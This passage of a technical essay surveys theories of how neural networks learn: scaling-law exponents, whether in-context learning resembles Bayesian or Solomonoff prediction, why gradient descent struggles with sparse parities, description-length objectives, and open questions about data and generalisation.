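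That calculation would use the wrong modes for a language model, because the model changes its features as it learns. The infinite-width limit also doesn't describe the effect of model size. An infinite network fits every example in a fixed dataset, and its size can't vary. Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of model size will need limits in which data and parameters grow together.

The many other candidate explanations include the number of dimensions the data effectively occupy and power laws in how often different skills are needed. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli and others ask both why the loss follows a power law and what sets its exponent. They trained models on artificial data such as random walks on graphs, and found power-law scaling even when the data had no explicit power law. This complicates the explanations that start from power laws in the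 data.

The most direct attempt to calculate an exponent is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start with how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Correlations between tokens n places apart fall as n^(−β), while the sampling noise in P tokens is about 1/√P. The model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about

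n* = P^(1/(2β)).

Knowing the previous n tokens brings the uncertainty about the next one to within n^(−γ) of its minimum. Substituting n* for n gives

loss − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

If β were 1, a million tokens would let the model use correlations up to about 1,000 tokens back, ignoring constants. If γ were also 0.325, the value they estimate for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, ten times as much data would reduce the excess loss by 31%.

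Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA on TinyStories and WikiText, and report that the formula agrees very well with the results. They describe it as the first theory to predict these exponents for modern language models on natural text. The agreement is more impressive than that of a fitted curve because the formula has no parameters to fit to the scaling curve itself.

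The formula still can't make predictions until someone has trained at least one good model. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so counting can't measure γ over them, and the researchers instead estimated it from the losses of trained models. Their estimates were consistent across three kinds of transformer. The formula also applies only when data are the limiting factor. Simon and colleagues cite this work as progress, but say that no framework can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

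The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its range n*, so that only the range limits its loss. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would need too many examples as the context grows. They can check whether a new architecture satisfies it only by training the architecture.

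## Do trained language models predict as an ideal learner would?

A language model learns in two ways. During training, gradient descent adjusts its weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model still adapts its predictions to the text it has just read, which is called in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a good model gives Lima a high probability without an explicit instruction to name capitals.

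*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. The network trains on data from many tasks and learns to adapt to a new task through its memory, without any gradient steps. For a transformer, this memory is the text in its context window. In-context learning is easier to compare with an ideal learner than training is, because researchers can compute the ideal prediction exactly for some artificial data.

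### Two coins

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads three-quarters of the time, and the other a quarter of the time. Someone repeatedly draws a coin, flips it many times, writes down the results and puts it back. A network trains on these sequences to predict each flip from the earlier ones, using the log loss. The data doesn't include which kind of coin produced each sequence.

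Of 1,024 sequences, about 96 begin with heads, heads, tails. About 72 of these come from the first kind of coin and 24 from the second. The next flip is heads in three-quarters of the 72 and a quarter of the 24, or 54 + 6 = 60 sequences. If the network gives heads a probability q after this opening, its total loss there is

−60 ln q − 36 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 60/96 = 0.625.

A Bayesian who knows what is in the bag gives the same probability of heads, 0.625. After heads, heads, tails, the probability that the coin is of the first kind is 72/96 = 3/4, so the weighted average of the two coins' probabilities of heads is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because log loss is lowest when predictions match the frequencies in the data, and those frequencies follow Bayes' rule.

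The same argument works for any collection of sources. The Bayesian mixture whose prior is how often each source occurs in training has the lowest expected log loss. A network that learns this mixture performs amortised inference, meaning that it does most of the computation during training and can then make each prediction quickly. But the argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and admit that the conclusion is tautological once they are made.

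### Testing language models for consistency

Xie and others proposed in 2021 that language models learn from examples by implicit Bayesian inference. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' summary of the idea, a model trained on long, coherent documents infers a concept that the examples share. The prompt about Peru would then be evidence about the kind of document it comes from.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this using the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian must give the same prediction for the next observation as for any later one. In the coin example, the probability of heads on the fourth flip is 0.625. Suppose the Bayesian guesses that flip at random with this probability and then treats the guess as data. If the guess is heads, the prediction for the fifth flip rises to 0.70, and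 if it is tails, the prediction falls to 0.50. The average is 0.625 × 0.70 + 0.375 × 0.50 = 0.625, so the Bayesian's own guesses add no information on average.

The martingale property matters in practice. A drug company with results for 50 of 100 patients might use a language model to fill in the rest. If the model lacks the property, the conclusion can depend on the order in which it fills in the missing results.

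Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each model read 50 coin flips and then continued the sequence. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a reference Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models continued for 100 flips. When the data were 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

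The researchers also measured how quickly the models became more certain of a coin's bias as they read more flips. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian learner would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but their results reject only a narrower claim. Small errors accumulate over long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error within 100 steps. The researchers recognised this and relied mainly on short continuations.

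The test also assumes that a Bayesian would treat the order of the data as irrelevant. After heads, tails, heads, tails, a Bayesian who suspects that the sequence alternates will expect heads next and then tails, which violates the martingale property. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to such patterns, so it doesn't satisfy the property exactly either. The models' failure is a defect when the user knows that order is irrelevant, as in a clinical trial, but it doesn't rule out that the models are making Bayesian predictions with a broader prior.

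The tested models all date from 2023 or earlier, and theorists have continued to defend the Bayesian view since then. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) for the claim that in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference, and Wan and Mei (2025) for the stronger claim that it resembles Solomonoff induction. The stronger claim needs to specify a language and limits because, as Sterkenburg pointed out, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of the two.

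### Training on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues did fix the target in advance. If the training sequences come from random programs in a given language, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is Solomonoff induction for that language, subject to the limits set on the programs. Their language, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions for moving along a memory tape, changing values, looping and printing. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use up to 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols.

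They compared transformers with several recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. These included LSTMs, a widely used type, and versions with an added stack or tape. They trained three sizes of each architecture on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

They also trained networks on simpler sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the ideal Bayesian prediction for these sources. On 6,000 test sequences, the largest transformer matched the ideal predictor and the largest LSTM came close. This is the clearest evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that predicts almost exactly as a specified Bayesian predictor would.

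Nobody can compute the ideal prediction for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit on its loss. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed redundant instructions and calculated the limit from the probability of drawing the shortened program. Every network had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks had lower losses than smaller ones. The researchers consider this non-trivial because the networks never saw the programs.

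But the limit includes only one program per sequence, while Solomonoff induction adds up the probabilities of all programs that print it. If 1,024 equally long programs print the same sequence, Solomonoff induction's loss is ten bits below the limit. Beating the limit therefore doesn't show how close a network is to the ideal, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal, as Solomonoff induction is.

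Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training on program outputs helps with other tasks. Transformers trained only on these outputs showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, and LSTMs improved most on the simpler sources. The researchers note that ordinary language models have an advantage here because they train on text written by people, which suits the tasks people care about and which a random program would almost never produce.

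One remedy is to make useful programs more likely. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, changing the programs' probabilities keeps the mixture universal, as long as every program remains possible. A different sampling method increased the yield of what they call interesting programs by a factor of 137.

### Compression and learning without real data

Any predictor can also compress files, and a lower log loss means a smaller file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang and others, 2023) treated language models as compressors. As with compressed labels, the full description has to include the model, and a model with seven billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes.

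The same measure lets researchers compare predictions of text, images and sound, because a computer stores all of them as bytes, each of which takes eight bits uncompressed. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use the measure in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* to test models that have never trained on real data.

They train two transformers together from random weights. The generator writes programs for a universal machine, and the learner predicts the bytes those programs print. The generator's reward is large when an output would push the learner's weights strongly along the line of their recent movement. Programs the learner has already mastered hardly move the weights, and noise tends to push them in unrelated directions. Rewarding unpredictable output would fail, because adding random bytes can make a program's output arbitrarily hard to predict.

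The learner's loss on real data followed a scaling law, falling towards a fitted floor as a power of the amount of computation. The table compares the exponents with published values for models trained on real data.

| Data | Self-play | Training on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.066 or 0.145, depending on byte order | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
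| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

With an exponent of 0.123, ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. The floor is higher for a model that was never trained on English words or facts, so models with similar exponents can have different losses. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that patterns common to many kinds of data may account for an important part of what models gain from more real data.

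The learner could also adapt to new tasks in context. After enough examples, it almost always reversed strings correctly and recalled which items were paired. On addition, it first predicted the bytes most common overall. After a few examples it began to copy earlier bytes, then became much less confident after several wrong answers. It got the lower four binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper four as well after about eight.

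In a separate run, Cowsik and colleagues replaced the generator with a fixed distribution that favours short programs, as Solomonoff's prior does. The learner improved much more slowly on real data and showed little in-context learning. In 164 million programs drawn from the fixed distribution, the only recognisable number sequences were arithmetic ones such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The generator had produced Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while the fixed distribution would need more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce them.

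Cowsik and colleagues present self-play as an efficient approximation to universal prediction, but in this comparison the distribution closer to Solomonoff's prior gave the worse results. The gains came from concentrating on programs that a small network can learn from at its current stage, and which programs those are depends on the network as much as on the programs themselves.

The experiment was also limited to models with fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers chose the learning rate and other settings by the loss on web text and DNA, so real data had some influence on the models even though no gradients came from it. A simpler synthetic source, based on artificial grammars, gave better results on text and code but worse ones on images, music and speech.

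Training on artificial data can still reduce the amount of real data a model needs later. When a 24-million-parameter model started from the self-play weights, it needed 320 million tokens of real audio to converge instead of 496 million, not counting the self-play itself. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Peter Bloem had earlier pretrained models on random data passed through randomly initialised networks. According to Cowsik and colleagues, this too improved predictions on real data and could speed up later training.

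### Why the question about training remains

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that No Free Lunch applies to these networks too. Even if the training sequences come from Solomonoff's prior, a network that fits them could still predict anything on unseen sequences, so the synthetic data alone can't explain good predictions there.

In the coin example, the opening heads, heads, tails occurs about 96 times among 1,024 training sequences, and matching the frequencies of the flips that follow it gives nearly the right answer. But almost every opening of 20 flips occurs only once. If the next flip was heads, predicting heads with certainty gives the lowest training loss, whereas a Bayesian would usually give heads a probability close to either 0.75 or 0.25. A network that predicts as the Bayesian does has a higher training loss than it could have, so something other than the loss must explain its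 prediction.

More data moves the problem to longer openings but doesn't remove it. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on 64 million sequences that used an alphabet of 17 symbols. That alphabet allows about seven billion openings of eight symbols, so training covered fewer than 1% of them. Training on the log loss pushes a network towards Bayesian predictions after openings that occur often. Whether it also makes them after other openings depends on its inductive bias.

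Their tests on longer sequences show how much this bias matters. The largest transformer matched the ideal predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, but transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024. LSTMs trained on the same kind of data, with the same loss, did much better at that length. No training sequence was that long, so how each network predicted beyond 256 symbols depended on its architecture and the solution gradient descent found.

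## What would an ideal learner learn that networks do not?

We can test the claim that training approximates an ideal learner by finding rules that the ideal would learn quickly and checking whether networks learn them too. But there are at least three candidate ideals: Solomonoff induction, a bounded version that mixes only programs that run within fixed time and memory limits, and a Bayesian learner whose prior comes from drawing the network's weights at random. Bushnaq's derivation, published by the AI research company Goodfire, covers all three. It shows that each one's extra loss is at most roughly the number of bits needed to specify a good predictor, either as a program or as a setting of the weights.

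### Parity

In a parity problem, each input is a string of n random bits, and the label is the sum modulo 2 of k of those bits. The learner doesn't know which k. With n = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700 possible sets of bits, so a program for the rule needs only about 17 bits beyond some fixed instructions.

It takes very few examples to determine the set. A wrong set gives the correct label on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong sets. After 24 examples, the expected number of wrong sets that still fit them all is 161,700/2²⁴, or about 0.01.

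If the labels contain no errors, the learner doesn't even have to search through the sets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each example gives a linear equation. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't. If the inputs 100, 110 and 011 all have label 1, then modulo 2

s₁ = 1, s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1,

so s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, is fast even for large n and needs only slightly more than n examples.

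Networks do much worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on parities of randomly chosen sets of input bits, where the sets could be any size. The networks had one hidden layer, wide enough to represent every parity. With about 30 input bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

### Why the gradients reveal so little

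Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if they share all but one bit. A learner that has found two of the three hidden bits therefore does no better than chance by predicting the parity of those two.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to limit what a gradient can reveal. Write the labels h(x) as +1 or −1, let p(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be the derivative of that output with respect to one weight. For the loss ½(p − h)², the average gradient for that weight is

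E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)].

Only the second term depends on the target. Since the parities are uncorrelated with one another, g can't correlate strongly with many of them, and the squares of its correlations with all of them add up to at most E[g²]. With N possible targets, the target's average squared effect on the whole gradient is therefore at most

G²/N,

where G² is the sum of E[g²] over all the weights.

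With 30 bits there are about a billion parities, so the typical effect is at most about G/33,000. The random error in an average over B examples is about G/√B, so the effect stands out only after about a billion examples. The bound holds for any architecture, however deep or wide.

The argument is closely related to the statistical-query model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, a learner can query only the average of a quantity it chooses, not individual examples, and each answer may be wrong by up to a fixed tolerance. Learning arbitrary parities then takes either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it combines individual examples exactly.

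SGD also uses individual examples, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of inputs. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) adds that the statistical query model usually allows the worst possible errors in its answers, whereas SGD's noise comes from random sampling. It cites work by Abbe and Sandon in which SGD learned parities by training a highly artificial network.

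Barzilai and Shamir then prove a limit for standard SGD without using statistical queries. Their targets, a continuous version of parity, rise and fall periodically along a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. Each SGD step adds multiples of the current input to the first layer's weights. When the gradient carries little signal, these additions behave like a random walk, and the weights' alignment with the hidden direction stays around 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. Two-layer networks trained this way can't learn these targets if the number of examples grows only polynomially with d.

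These results concern particular families of targets. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that ReLU networks with width proportional to n can represent some targets that full-batch gradient descent can't learn in polynomially many steps. It also notes that gradient descent may still learn most targets efficiently.

### The cost of each extra hidden bit

Networks can learn parities of a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including transformers, to compute the parity of two to four hidden bits in inputs of up to 30 bits. With a suitable learning rate, most architectures solved every case within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for most of the run and then rose suddenly.

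The networks were not finding the set by random search, because some of the million runs would then have succeeded near the start, and none did. The time a run took also depended much more on its starting weights than on the examples it saw.

The gradient is slightly larger for the hidden bits from the start. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, give its size as about n^(−(k−1)/2) for the hidden bits and n^(−(k+1)/2) for the others. With n = 100 and k = 3, that is 0.01 compared with 0.0001. Sampling error with B examples is about 1/√B, so detecting a signal of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, or about n^(k−1) in general. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a result by Kou and others that a version of SGD using only the signs of the gradients also needs about this many.

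The table shows these estimates for 100 input bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors for gradient descent.

| Hidden bits | Possible sets | Examples that determine the set (99% of the time) | Examples for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 19 | 100 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 24 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 29 | 1 million |
| 6 | 1.2 billion | 37 | 10 billion |

The last column assumes that training uses each example only once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples could reduce the number to about n^(k/2). For six hidden bits that would be about a million, which is still far more than 37.

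### Rules that networks can learn in stages

Adding terms to a target can make it much easier to learn. With inputs of +1 or −1, Abbe and colleagues compare the product x₁x₂x₃x₄, which is a parity, with the staircase function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

In the staircase, each term the network learns makes the next one easier to find, but when the target is the product alone, the network has to find all four variables at once.

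They measure this difficulty by a function's leap. If the terms are ordered so that each adds as few new variables as possible to those before it, the leap is the largest number added at once. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the product. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ also has a leap of 4, because its last term adds four variables.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD takes about n^(leap−1) steps, and never fewer than about n. They prove a version for a limited class of functions and a modified form of SGD. In one experiment with 100 inputs, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each containing the variables of the term before it. The network learned them in that order, with a long plateau before each new term. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already proved that two-layer networks can learn from a number of examples proportional to n only if the leap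 is 1, and that a leap of 1 is almost always enough.

Labels for intermediate steps help in a similar way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several images, each showing a sloping line, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Training was much faster when the labels also included the slope of each line. Without these slope labels, networks made no visible progress on larger versions of the problem.

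An ideal learner would learn both the staircase and the product easily. Gradient descent learns the staircase more easily than the product, even though the staircase takes slightly longer to describe. This is what we would expect from Furman's suggestion about building programs piece by piece.

### Which ideals parity counts against

With clean labels, parity counts against the claim that gradient descent approximates either of the two ideals based on programs. A short, fast program computes the rule, so limits on running time don't explain why gradient descent fails to learn it. Finding the rule doesn't take too much computation either, since Gaussian elimination does it efficiently.

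Elimination fails when some labels are wrong. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that any algorithm would then need a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k, even if very few labels are wrong. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief. The bounded ideal would still learn the rule, because it limits how long each program runs but not how long the search through programs takes. Gradient descent fails on noisy parity and so falls short of both ideals, but every practical method probably does too.

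A Bayesian who uses the network's own prior may need many more than 37 examples to find six hidden bits among 100. Barak and colleagues note that a randomly initialised network's chance of correlating noticeably with a given sparse parity is exponentially small in n, the number of input bits. But a few tens of thousands of examples should be enough, because a network needs only about k hidden units to compute a parity of k bits. Specifying six units with 100 incoming weights each, at ten bits per weight, takes about 6,000 bits.

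This estimate is rough and assumes that the network isn't much wider than necessary, but it is far below the 10 billion examples in the table, or the million that Abbe and colleagues conjecture SGD needs when it reuses examples. Parity is therefore also evidence against the idea that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler. This is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' results, which showed close agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling on much easier problems, such as telling odd digits from even ones.

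### Rewarding short descriptions directly

Ordinary training doesn't reward short descriptions, so an objective that does might help. Abudy, Well and colleagues tested one in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), using six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one language, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two others, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, contain strings of correctly matched brackets, with one kind of bracket in Dyck-1 and two in Dyck-2.

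For each language, they had a small recurrent network that predicts the next symbol with the correct probabilities. Their objective is the MDL total, with weights written as fractions, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than the smaller number 1117/50,000. Gradient descent can't minimise this objective because the bit count isn't differentiable, so they used a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes a population of networks and keeps those that score better.

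The table shows the percentage by which the selected network's test loss exceeded the best possible value. L1 penalises the absolute values of the weights, and L2 penalises their squares.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a and b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a, b and c | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
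| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(A negative value is possible because the test set is finite.)

On four of the languages, MDL selected a correct or nearly correct network. On Dyck-2 and the fragment of English, it selected a shorter network that was slightly wrong. For Dyck-2, this network took 327 bits, 252 fewer than the correct one, and added only about 9 bits to the description of the training data, so an MDL learner should choose it. The correct network would give the shorter total description only with nearly 30 times as much data.

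These experiments show which networks score well, but not whether a search would find them, because the starting population already included the correct network. Abudy and colleagues say that Lan and others had earlier used an MDL objective to find networks that learned several formal languages perfectly, but failed on Dyck-2 because of limits on the search. Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent at the correct weights for three of the languages, using the ordinary loss with and without the L1 and L2 penalties. Training moved the weights away and slightly increased the test loss. Standard training therefore doesn't approximate MDL on these tasks, but the experiments don't test whether gradient descent could do so with a suitable objective.

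Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built a description-length objective that gradient descent can minimise. It replaces each weight of a transformer with a probability distribution, and weights take few bits to describe if they cluster around a few shared values. They prove that, as the limits on the model's time and memory grow, the shortest achievable total description length approaches that of the best program-based description, up to a constant. The proof uses a transformer that interprets a program stored in extra tokens before the input. As with Solomonoff induction, the constant could be large compared with a small dataset.

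They tested the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The difficulty is applying the rule to longer strings, since every bit counts and there is no hidden set to find. They trained on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits and tested on strings of 21 to 40 bits. For comparison, they compiled a short parity program into transformer weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings (%) |
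|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 56.4 |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4 |
| Compiled from a program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100 |

The short solution scores far better under the objective, but training from random weights didn't find it. The trained network was a much longer description than a list of the 100,000 labels, which would take only 100,000 bits. These results are for Adam, and plain SGD did worse, with 49.6% accuracy on longer strings.

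In a smaller experiment, Shaw and colleagues found one likely cause. The shared distribution of weight values collapsed to a single peak, so training lost the savings that come from clustering the weights around several values. Other training methods might avoid this. As it stands, the experiment counts against gradient descent as an approximation to either program-based ideal, because the rule is short and quick to run. It doesn't show whether a Bayesian with the network's ordinary prior would find the rule, because the compiled weights may be very improbable under that prior.

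### Using a language model to search

Even when a short program runs quickly, finding it by trying every program may take too long. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) considers programs of 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten. By the paper's bound, about 560 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence, but there are 10²⁰ such programs, too many for anyone to run.

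In one study, researchers asked a pretrained language model to propose programs, ran each proposal, and kept the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. With 200 labelled examples, this method often recovered the exact rule for tasks such as parity, bracket matching and recognising prime numbers. Transformers trained with SGD on the same tasks often fitted the training data but failed to generalise reliably to longer inputs.

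In the prime-number task, the language model first proposed rules about digits, then rules about remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for recognising primes, which matched every label. The model had probably read about this test during pretraining, so the method used more data than the 200 examples. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, a fair comparison would give the ideal learner access to the same text.

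The result still shows that finding these rules is computationally feasible if the learner has the right background knowledge. It also shows that gradient descent can train a network that is good at proposing short programs, even though training directly on a task often fails to find them.

### When a simple rule is the wrong one

A network can also fail by learning a rule that is too simple, such as identifying an animal by the background of its photograph. Whether this shortcut learning departs from what an ideal learner would do depends on the data.

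Suppose the background predicts the correct label for 95% of the training photographs and the animal's shape predicts it for all of them, but the shape rule takes 200 more bits to describe. Under the background rule, describing the labels takes another 0.29 bits per photograph. With fewer than about 700 photographs, MDL therefore selects the background rule too. With 10,000 photographs, describing the labels under the background rule takes about 2,860 bits, so the shape rule is clearly better.

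Gradient descent is less likely to switch from background to shape, because its push towards shape is proportional to the network's average error. At the start, the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, so that error is 0.5. Once it predicts from the background with 95% confidence, its error is 0.05 on most photographs and 0.95 on the exceptions. The average is then 0.095, and the push towards shape is about a fifth as strong. If the network then memorises the exceptions, the push almost disappears.

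With 10,000 photographs, such a network would differ from both program-based ideals, provided that the rule about shape runs within the bounded learner's limits. It would differ from the Bayesian with the network's own prior only if parameter settings that use shape take up more of the parameter space than those that use the background and memorise 500 exceptions. Which settings take up more space depends on the architecture.

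If the background predicts the correct label for every training photograph, relying on it is consistent with all three ideals. Rules based on background and on shape both fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that prefers short descriptions chooses the background. When photographs with unusual backgrounds arrive, an ideal learner that sees their correct labels will switch to shape, but a trained network whose weights no longer change can keep making the same mistake.

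## What is missing before training could count as a principled algorithm?

An algorithm can fall short of an ideal and still be principled, provided we know what it approximates and how far short it falls. Markov chain samplers are a fair standard for neural network training, and they suggest four requirements:

- a target that someone can define without mentioning the algorithm
- a measure of distance from that target
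- a proof, or at least a well-tested law, that more computation reduces the distance
- settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that follow from the theory instead of trial and error

The table shows how far each account of training meets them.

| Account | Defined target | Measure of distance | More computation reduces it | Settings from theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampling | Yes, given a prior and likelihood | Yes | Proved for Langevin dynamics with small steps, not for ordinary SGD | Only near one minimum, under assumptions that deep networks break |
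| Program search | Yes, given a language and limits | Extra loss, but computing it is infeasible | No proof, and parity counts against it | No |
| Infinite networks | Yes, given a scaling rule | Yes | Proved for greater width in some architectures | Partly: learning rates carry over to wider networks |
| Implicit bias | Only in simple models | Only in simple models | Proved for linear models | Partly: the learning rate limits sharpness, but theory doesn't give its best value |

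Most of the guarantees don't cover ordinary deep networks. Even an account that met all four requirements would have to explain why its target suits the data.

### No theory of natural data

Simon and colleagues list regularities that many kinds of data share. In images and sounds, fine detail is often weaker than coarse structure by a predictable amount. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Images and texts are also made of parts that are made of smaller parts.

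These regularities explain only some of what networks learn. If we shuffle all the words in a book, Zipf's law still holds, but the book has lost almost everything a language model could learn from it.

The blogger criticalpoints, in a sympathetic response called *thoughts on learning mechanics*, has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. The closest candidate mentioned there is the single-index model, in which the label depends on one weighted sum of the inputs:

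y = g(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d).

For a picture with 10,000 pixels, the learner has to find 10,000 weights and the curve g that turns the weighted sum of the pixels into an output. This is far easier than learning an arbitrary function of the pixels, and researchers have worked out how the shape of g affects how hard the weights are to find. But no single weighted sum of pixels separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats.

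Some people think the answer lies mostly in the data. One commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC's 2026 review of Simon and colleagues' paper, argues that we should look there because sophisticated theories of training have had so little success with large language models. But the commenter also gives an example that shows how far we are from a theory of data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out from the loss functions of the three tasks.

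LawrenceC replies that generalisation must depend on the learner as well as the data, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues also want theories of both. They suspect that networks learn mainly from a small set of statistics of the data, but identifying those statistics is still an open problem.

### No agreed measure of complexity

Researchers who think training favours simple functions disagree about what "simple" means. Simon and colleagues mention program length, circuit size and the size of the weights as candidates, and ask whether training minimises any of them exactly.

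The parity of six hidden bits is simple by all three measures, since it has a short program, a circuit of five small operations, and a small network with modest weights. Yet gradient descent learns some longer staircase functions far more easily. If training minimises one of these measures, it does so only among the functions that gradient descent can reach.

A better measure might therefore include how easily a learner can build the function in stages. It might also depend on the optimiser, since SGD and Adam can favour different features. But we must be able to calculate the measure without training a network, or "simple" would just mean "easy for networks to learn" and the explanation would be circular. Flatness is another popular candidate, but *thoughts on learning mechanics* suggests that it may stand in for a more fundamental property that nobody has yet identified.

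### When models see most text only once

Much of the theory tries to explain why the generalisation gap is small. For large language models this is often the wrong quantity. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) divides the loss on new text into three parts:

loss = irreducible error + approximation gap + generalisation gap.

The irreducible error comes from the unpredictability of the text. The approximation gap is the training loss minus the irreducible error. Suppose no predictor could achieve a loss below 2 bits per token, and a model's loss is 2.90 bits on its training text and 2.91 on new text. The approximation gap is then 0.90 bits and the generalisation gap only 0.01.

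The generalisation gap is small because developers usually train these models on most of their text only once. Each batch is new when the model reaches it, so the loss on that batch, measured just before the update, is a test loss. A small gap isn't evidence of learning, because a model that always guesses uniformly has a gap of zero. A theory of generalisation must explain why training on some text lowers the loss on other text. This is still generalisation, but in a single pass it appears mainly as a shrinking approximation gap.

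*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a change of paradigm. Researchers used to have far more computing power than they needed to fit the training set, so they concentrated on preventing overfitting. With language models, they concentrate on scale, and some standard advice about regularisation may no longer hold. Trial and error also becomes harder, because the method that works best on small models can be worse than others on large ones, and a developer may be able to train a large model only once.

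Overfitting may soon matter again. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. After five years at those rates, there would be 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much computation, so developers would have to reuse text. In experiments limited to 200 million tokens, standard recipes overfitted if the model was too large or the data was repeated too often. With regularisation tuned for each model size, the loss kept falling as models grew.

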